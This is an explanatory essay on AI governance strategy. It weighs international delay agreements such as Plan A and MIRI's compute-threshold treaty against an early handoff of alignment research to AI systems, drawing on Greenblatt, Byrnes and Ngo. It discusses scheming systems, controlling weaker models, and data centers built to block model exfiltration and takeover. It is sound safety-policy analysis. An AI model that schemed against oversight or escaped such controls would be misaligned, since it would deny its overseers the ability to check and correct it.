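A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement thinks researchers will probably discover and publish a far more efficient learning algorithm, after which limits on data centers would no longer help. This commenter would also restrict the exchange of ideas among researchers. An author replied that such restrictions would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, but that he was open to them if the political will appeared. Another commenter thought about 90% of progress in algorithms depends on large amounts of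 computing power. If so, the plan can hold for a decade, whereas a published algorithm of the kind the first commenter expects could end it in any year.

Alexander's remaining reasons also get stronger with time. Better chips and algorithms will eventually let small groups train dangerous AI on hardware that nobody can monitor. Meanwhile, people stay exposed to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other dangers that advanced AI might help prevent. He thinks these considerations allow decades, but not centuries.

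These considerations don't establish 2040 as the exact date. In the scenario, people give AI systems final control over matters such as nuclear weapons around that year, once they are very confident that the systems are aligned. Superintelligence follows soon afterward, but Alexander says this is only to keep the story moving. If the aligned systems said they needed until 2100 to be sure of the next step, he would give them that time, because they would by then be guarding against the human conflicts that make a long pause risky.

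The authors also sketch a Plan S, a complete shutdown of AI development, and one of them wrote in the discussion that it might be better than Plan A. Some supporters hope it would gain more than 25 years. But under this plan, chip factories could keep expanding slowly, and a commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement warned that several decades of better chips would make the eventual takeoff much faster. The commenter would instead shrink the chip supply and ban research on more efficient chips. If the shutdown then failed, the race would take longer to resume, which would leave time to negotiate another deal.

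### Whether governments would agree

Friedman reports that Plan A's individual authors give it a 3–15% chance of happening, and 80,000 Hours gives a range of 5–20% for Plan A or something like it. Even if governments adopt it, Kokotajlo sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe. That is about twice Greenblatt's 7% for the international plan, though Greenblatt was estimating only the risk of an AI takeover.

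Friedman argues that the scenario treats a shared interest as a workable bargain. China would want access to American algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington would be least willing to make. A deal that preserved the American lead would look to Beijing like containment. Better inspections can show whether a country is keeping to the deal, but they can't make the terms acceptable. If Friedman is right, the two countries would find it hardest to agree about the American lead, which is also what gives the United States time to negotiate.

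The critique of the AI Futures Project's plan adds that the deal has no procedure for settling disputes. In one episode, set in 2031, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning after its release. American regulators want to ban this, Chinese regulators don't, and the two presidents bargain and threaten each other until they agree. The critic doubts that either country would put its economy at the other's mercy without knowing how they would resolve such cases. An author replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose, and that transparency with case-by-case bargaining would still be much better than the present situation. That may be true, but a ceiling on AI research is a weak basis for a ten-year pause if the presidents have to settle each dispute themselves.

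Time is also short before the deal begins. Alexander estimates that the monitoring equipment would take one to two years to prepare. Kokotajlo puts its initial cost in the single-digit billions of dollars, a small sum next to what companies spend on data centers. But Friedman points out that, by the project's own assessment, core work on inspections and large-scale monitoring either has not started or is behind schedule. Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028, less than two and a half years after the scenario appeared. Unless governments or companies start building the equipment well before they agree to use it, the takeoff could begin before the equipment is ready.

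Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. Friedman would also build an agreement in steps, starting with crisis hotlines, shared tests for specific dangerous capabilities and limited inspections of civilian data centers. Governments could start on these steps much sooner than on a grand bargain. But hotlines and shared tests don't slow AI research, so the window would get longer only once the two countries agreed to limit that research.

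## Whether a short window favors delay or handoff

People cite a short window as a reason for both delay and handoff. Some want to hold AI back because nobody could check the most capable systems in a few months, while others want to hand the remaining work to AI systems early because nobody could negotiate a treaty in that time. Both claims may be true, so the length of the window alone doesn't settle which course is better.

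### Three durations and four cases

The choice between delay and handoff depends on how the length of the window compares with the time two tasks would still take when it opens. The first is for developers to make handoff trustworthy, which includes testing the systems and correcting the faults they find. The second is for governments or companies to establish restraint, meaning a limit on AI capabilities that holds in practice.

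With invented numbers and a 12-month window, there are four cases:

| Case | Time needed for handoff | Time needed for restraint | What fits into the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick testing, slow politics | 9 months | 18 months | Handoff only |
| Slow testing, quick politics | 24 months | 9 months | Restraint only |
| Both quick | 9 months | 9 months | Both |
| Both slow | 24 months | 18 months | Neither |

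If testing is quick but politics is slow, developers should prepare for handoff, and the AI systems could then help arrange restraint. If testing is the slower of the two, governments can stop the growth of capabilities in month nine and give developers the other 15 months they need. When both are quick, restraint should usually come first because it leaves open the option of an irreversible handoff later. The exception is a deal so fragile that its collapse would leave people worse off than before.

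If the window is too short either to finish testing an AI system or to negotiate an agreement to delay, every option is risky. Unless governments can agree on temporary limits while they negotiate, this slightly favors handoff, because a partly tested system may still prove trustworthy, whereas an unfinished agreement may restrain nobody.

The best course differs across the four cases, even though the window is the same length in each. Nothing in the table would fit in a six-month window, and everything would fit in 24 months. A shorter window makes both delay and handoff harder, and it favors handoff only if developers can speed up testing more than governments can speed up the political process.

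The two requirements may also grow as the window shrinks, because a fast takeoff gives governments less warning and leaves developers with fewer weak systems to practice on.

### The case for delay

The main argument for delay is that, in a short window, people would have to rely on AI systems before they had time to check them. After handoff, those systems train their successors, so an unnoticed fault could pass from one generation to the next. Developers who delay unnecessarily lose time and some of the benefits of better AI, but they can resume development.

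Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that it is probably impossible to build an aligned superintelligence at the maximum possible speed. He compares safety measures to the seat belts and airbags that make a car more expensive. In AI, safety measures can also take time. If they added a quarter to the computation in each training run, a 90-day run on the same chips would take about 112 days, and four generations would take three months longer, which could be a company's whole lead.

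He also argues from general experience that most things take more than three months. This is weak evidence about research that AI does at many times human speed, but better evidence about the parts people have to do themselves.

An agreement would let people decide how long to wait based on evidence about safety rather than a competitor's progress. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes this as the basic purpose of Plan A, since neither country would have to worry that the other was cutting corners. Some of what people need to learn may take years. In a discussion of the plan, one of its authors at the AI Futures Project conceded that making AI philosophically competent enough for handoff may be very difficult. The author mostly relied on having more time, since many people would work with roughly human-level systems for many years and would, with luck,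 make progress.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes halting progress even earlier, before AI can automate AI research. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about four times the upper limit. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. People could still use existing AI systems.

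The MIRI researchers give two reasons not to wait until AI is closer to being dangerous. First, nobody can reliably predict when a dangerous capability will appear, so waiting might mean setting limits too late. Second, once someone has trained a dangerous system, or one that can do much of AI research, governments have to control how people run it as well as how they train new ones. That requires more invasive inspections, so restraint would take longer to establish just as the window was closing.

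Their agreement also bans research that leads toward superintelligence. They cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, the 16-chip limit would have to fall to about five chips after one year and to less than one after three to keep the same level of safety. Some advances come much faster, such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which produced roughly two years of such progress at once.

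Scher and colleagues at MIRI doubt that a short pause would be enough even if AI did the alignment research. Like Rogero, they worry that systems weak enough to be fairly safe won't be able to solve alignment quickly. Developers would also need good reason to believe the systems were aligned or under control. The researchers accept that such a plan might work if developers were much more cautious than they are today, but consider it an irresponsible gamble.

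Stopping this early greatly hampers safety research, because it gives up the AI labor that would become available later in the window. Scher and colleagues expect the halt might have to last for decades. Alignment research might also run out of things to study during the halt. A commenter on Byrnes's essay about the last stage of AI development thought researchers would eventually have run out if machine learning had stayed at its 2007 level for 50 years, though the commenter believed they were still very far from running out. The agreement makes most sense for people who think the later labor would be too dangerous to use or too hard to check.

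### Whether restraint could arrive in time

None of the nuclear treaties described earlier went from first talks to entry into force in less than 21 months. If governments start negotiating when a 12-month window opens, they will probably finish too late. This is a serious objection to a treaty negotiated from scratch, but governments can do much of the work before the window opens.

Scher and colleagues have written a complete draft so that governments can negotiate from it once their leaders decide to act. They also describe a staged version that begins with transparency and confidence-building measures. Only the United States and China would sit on the governing council at first, which would make the rules quicker to change.

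A draft can't create the necessary political will, which Scher and colleagues admit does not exist yet. They expect it to appear once leaders understand the danger, but in a fast takeoff, that may happen very late. Alexander writes in *Introducing Plan A* that even a nimble and competent government would struggle to respond to an intelligence explosion that took a year or two.

Governments can act faster within their own borders. In early 2020, many of them closed schools and businesses within weeks of recognizing the pandemic as an emergency. A national limit on AI could also come quickly, but it would delay development for less time than an international one. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A pause by the United States and China, without enforcement elsewhere, would probably last a couple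 of years.

Even a six-month pause could be enough to reach the next stage. In the case where both testing and politics are slow, the United States could pause alone from the end of the 12-month window until month 18, when the two countries would complete their agreement. The agreement would then provide time for the last six months of testing. This schedule fails if the talks run a month late or the competitor is closer than expected, but it shows that a country doesn't need a finished treaty when the window closes.

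### The case for early handoff

In Redwood Research's essay on deferring to AI systems, Greenblatt argues for an early handoff only when developers are in a hurry and can't get more time. In that case, he thinks their best option is probably to hand off to systems only slightly above the minimum capability. He thinks a rushed handoff poses huge risks and would much prefer more time.

A short window may favor handoff for two reasons. First, if developers insist on understanding every step of the AIs' work, their project slows to human speed, and less careful projects overtake it. Second, refusing to hand off may not keep developers in control. Greenblatt worries that they will keep increasing capabilities while putting off the work of handoff, because handing over decisions sounds scarier than building a more powerful model. They could end up depending on a system that is much harder to align,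 without having done the work needed to trust it.

The choice of a barely capable system follows from the same concern. Weaker systems are less likely to scheme, their work is easier to oversee, and developers have a better chance of keeping them under control during training and in the months before handoff.

Using a more capable system may save little time if preparing for handoff takes most of it. Greenblatt expects that people will need at least a few months to make handoff safe. Suppose they need three months, and the systems then have to do research that would take humans a year. That research takes 18 days at 20 times human speed and less than a day at 500 times. The more capable system shortens the whole process by only about a sixth, and it is more likely to be scheming.

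The calculation changes if much more work remains after handoff. Five years of research would take three months at 20 times human speed but less than four days at 500 times, so the smarter system would cut the total time almost in half. Greenblatt answers that the first systems could study whether to hand over to a more capable successor, and they would have far more working time for that decision than people had.

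It is uncertain how capable the first systems must be for handoff. Greenblatt suggests that they should match top human experts in safety research, strategy and judgment, but he tentatively thinks they don't need to learn from experience as efficiently as those experts. If they do need to, handoff may come too late, because a system that learns that efficiently could learn from far more data than a person sees in a lifetime and quickly become superhuman. The minimum capability for handoff would then be above the threshold at which the window closes, so more months at a safe level would not help.

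### The basin of good deference

The systems that take over don't have to be perfect if they can build better successors. Greenblatt calls this hope the "basin of good deference". A system is in the basin if it is aligned, wise and competent enough to make its successors more so, with each generation correcting some of the faults it inherited. A system outside the basin might build worse successors, or make a strategic mistake from which nobody recovers.

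Improving the next generation takes effort away from capabilities, so the systems need the part of the lead that the developer kept in reserve. Greenblatt guesses that after a good start, the systems would have a better than 90% chance of success with about a month of lead. At 20 times human speed, they could do about 20 months of research in that month.

Success depends heavily on whether the first systems start in the basin. If developers who rush have a 50% chance of getting their systems into the basin, the overall chance of success is about 45%. If more time raises that 50% to 85%, the overall chance rises to about 77%. A month spent preparing the first systems may therefore be worth more than a month of lead left for those systems to use, though developers won't know exactly how much lead the systems need.

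Greenblatt is fairly confident that something like the basin exists but thinks it might be very hard to reach. Developers would have to find out whether their system was inside it, and a simple example suggests how long that could take. Suppose a system makes a serious mistake in 10% of its month-long research assignments. In the basin, each generation makes 20% fewer such mistakes than the last, and outside it, each makes 20% more:

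| Generation | Mistakes inside the basin | Mistakes outside the basin |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 10% |
| Second | 8% | 12% |
| Sixth | 3.3% | 25% |

By the sixth generation the difference is obvious, but developers have to decide much earlier. To tell a mistake rate of 8% from one of 12%, with a 5% chance of error either way, they need about 600 independent tests. The system might finish each test in a day or two, but if an expert takes a week to judge each result, 50 experts need 12 weeks to judge them all. That fits into a 12-month window but takes up nearly half of a six-month pause. If both rates were ten times lower, the developers would need about 6,600 tests, which would keep the same experts busy for two and a half years.

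Even these tests cover only one step between generations. In the trial described earlier, Claude Sonnet 5 helped align a more capable model, but nobody tested whether that model would do better at aligning its own successor. Developers could try longer chains on small models, but the later generations that matter most are too dangerous to build before handoff.

The tests also work only if the system behaves during them as it would after handoff. Greenblatt's plan relies on other work to rule out scheming first, and that work takes time. In a short window, developers might therefore have time to reject a bad system, but probably not to confirm that a system is in the basin.

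Greenblatt and the MIRI researchers disagree in large part about how much confirmation is enough. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting their proposed halt only after alignment researchers have a years-long record of success, which no handoff within a 12-month window could satisfy. Greenblatt would hand off once developers' best guess was that the alternatives were worse. He warns that handing off at that point could still be extremely risky if time was running out.

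### Work that has to start before the window opens

Whichever standard people choose, they can meet it sooner if they have done part of the work in advance. Byrnes, in *"Endgame safety" for AGI*, accepts that some safety work has to wait for the last stage of AI development, because nobody can analyze the code of an advanced system before someone has written it. But he rejects the argument that researchers should save their resources for that stage because they will know more by then.

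His main reason is that some work takes years no matter how many people do it. New concepts need time to mature, and people need time to accept them. The theories of evolution and plate tectonics became generally accepted only as older opponents died. Complex safety tools also take time to build and debug, and new researchers need training. Someone who discovers late that the whole approach to building AI is wrong may have no time to start again.

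Byrnes wrote this in 2023, and part of his argument is weaker now that AI agents find and test some training methods in hours. But they can't do much to make officials, researchers and the public change their minds faster, so his argument is strongest for agreements and for the human judgment that handoff requires. He also expects delay to become harder in the last stage, because many powerful actors will by then think a sprint to AGI is feasible.

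If both requirements are slow, a year of early work on each would leave 12 months for handoff and six for restraint. Both would just fit into the 12-month window. Some of the early work on handoff would probably be wasted, since researchers can only guess what the final systems will look like. Alexander recalls the economist Milton Friedman's view that real political change happens in a crisis and follows whatever plausible plan is ready. This is a reason to prepare an agreement even when nobody is willing to sign it.

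Governments could also sign an agreement in advance, with limits that take effect at a set trigger. For example, they might agree to stop training larger models once AI triples the research labor of any leading company. Until then the agreement would put little burden on them, which might make it acceptable to a government that doubts the danger is near.

This arrangement needs a trigger that people can detect and enough time to act afterward. *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* raises both points about Google's plan to adopt stricter measures as its models become more capable. The plan works only if capabilities grow fairly predictably, Google's tests reveal the dangerous ones, and enough time remains to develop protections. An international trigger has a further problem, because a company or government may want to hide having reached it.

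The trigger has to come early enough for the limits to take effect before the system crosses the closing threshold. Suppose inspectors need a month to confirm that a company has crossed the trigger, and the two countries need two more months to bring the limits into force. If each doubling of effective compute takes four months, a trigger set one doubling below the threshold leaves a month to spare. If progress has sped up to one doubling a month, the system crosses the threshold two months before the limits apply. At that pace, the trigger would have to be at least three doublings below the threshold.

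A limit on training computation is easier to verify than a limit on capability, but computation is a less accurate sign of danger. Governments could set both limits and act when either is reached. The more they fear a sudden jump in capability, the lower they have to set the limits. If the limits are low enough, the agreement looks much like the immediate halt that the MIRI researchers want.

### Using AI labor to buy time

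A developer can start by pursuing both delay and handoff. It can use early AI systems to design inspection tools or collect evidence for governments, while preparing for handoff in case no agreement comes. These efforts compete for some of the same staff and AI labor, so the developer has to decide how likely restraint must be to justify working toward it.

Suppose a rushed handoff has a 60% chance of success. Working on restraint as well lowers this to 55%, but if restraint is achieved and lasts, a later, more careful handoff has a 90% chance. The developer should work on both if the chance of achieving lasting restraint is more than about one in seven.

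That result depends a lot on whether restraint lasts. If restraint collapses half the time, and a handoff in the race that follows has only a 40% chance of success, the average chance of success under restraint falls from 90% to 65%. The developer would then need a 50% chance of getting restraint to justify the effort. Durability may matter more than speed, which is a reason to be careful with hasty agreements that let chips accumulate.

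AI systems can also help with the handoff before anyone fully trusts them. In the plan Alexander describes, expert-level systems run in guarded data centers whose outside connections are so slow that copying a model out would take decades. People use these systems to make later ones more trustworthy, and only then rely on the later ones for most alignment research. This could take much longer than a 12-month window, so the plan secures restraint in AI development first.

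With less time, developers could try to make handoff possible sooner. Greenblatt suggests improving the skills handoff requires, such as conceptual research and good judgment where feedback is poor, without making the system more capable in general. If this worked, the system would be ready for handoff while still fairly weak at everything else. He acknowledges that some of this work might speed up AI development overall.

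Handoff can also be partial. If a system is trustworthy in everything except strategy, people can keep making the strategic decisions until a later system is ready. Greenblatt would complete the handoff once the systems were well inside the basin, because human labor could quickly become too slow to compete. Without competition, people could divide the work this way for much longer.

### How slowly people might hand over control

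Richard Ngo, whom the AI Futures Project paid to criticize drafts of AI 2040, would prefer a far slower handover than the one in that scenario. There, alignment becomes a science in 2038, people begin to trust AI systems in 2039, and they hand over control in 2040. Ngo calls this extremely abrupt. He doubts that most people could understand the change and consent to it so quickly, even if experts were confident by then. He also objects to international regulators running the process, because he thinks the citizens of each country should decide how much influence AI has there.

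His criticism adds the time needed for public consent to the comparison of durations. Tests might convince experts in nine months, but public consent could take several elections, so a company that handed off in a 12-month window would almost certainly do so without it. Greenblatt's own plan for a leading company aims for a rapid handoff that may be "janky", or makeshift, which leaves no time for such a public decision.

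Alexander's version of the 2040 handover is partial, because human governments would continue to make day-to-day policy. The public would have less to agree to, but giving AI systems the final say over nuclear weapons is still a huge transfer of power. Ngo recommended removing all dates after the start of the deal, since the pace should depend on progress in alignment research and on what citizens vote for.

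A slower handover needs restraint that lasts. Ngo is more hopeful about this than many people who expect a race between the United States and China. He thinks AI will cause serious political disruption in both countries well before superintelligence, and that leaders who fear losing power at home will become cautious. Restraint could then begin with each country's own laws, which he thinks would give a later treaty a firmer basis. If he is right, restraint might take less time to establish than the record of arms control suggests. But a cautious government could still want the most capable AI for itself, and domestic laws that exempt secret projects would not lengthen the window.

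### If institutions have time to adapt

Ngo also expects a slower takeoff than the AI Futures Project does. In his median forecast, the AI industry gradually gains power until, in 10 to 20 years, control over AI matters about as much in world politics as control over the American or Chinese military does today. The window might then last many years, long enough for both testing and negotiation. Legislatures and courts could respond to problems as they appeared, and people could hand over tasks one at a time.

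Ngo's main evidence is the gap between AI's test scores and its effect on the world. He thinks that people shown today's scores 10 or 20 years ago would have predicted a transformed society. The gap may exist because AI relies on memorization more than its scores suggest, or because slow steps elsewhere in the economy limit its effects. But Ngo's leading explanation is that having many capable minds doesn't guarantee collective progress. Psychology has had many brilliant researchers, yet he thinks their work in recent decades has not produced a robust understanding of the mind. If automated researchers have the same difficulty, a company could use millions of them and still advance slowly.

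Kokotajlo replied that AI companies' revenue has grown faster than AI 2027 predicted. He also pointed out that using AI to speed up AI research is itself an effect on the world, probably the most important one, and that it is happening faster than almost everyone expected. His reply is a good answer to the evidence from the wider economy, because the length of the window depends on what happens inside AI companies, but it doesn't address the comparison with psychology, which also applies to research inside those companies. AI agents have failed to develop good ideas in open-ended projects, which gives that comparison some support, though better models may soon succeed.

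A long window would also make some of the proposed measures harder to justify. If takeoff lasted 20 years, a halt at 10^24 operations would hold back useful AI long before the danger was close, and an early handoff would give up human control unnecessarily. Preparation carries much less of this risk. Inspection equipment, draft agreements and trained reviewers would still be useful in a slow takeoff, and governments that had them could wait for better evidence before deciding whether to use them.
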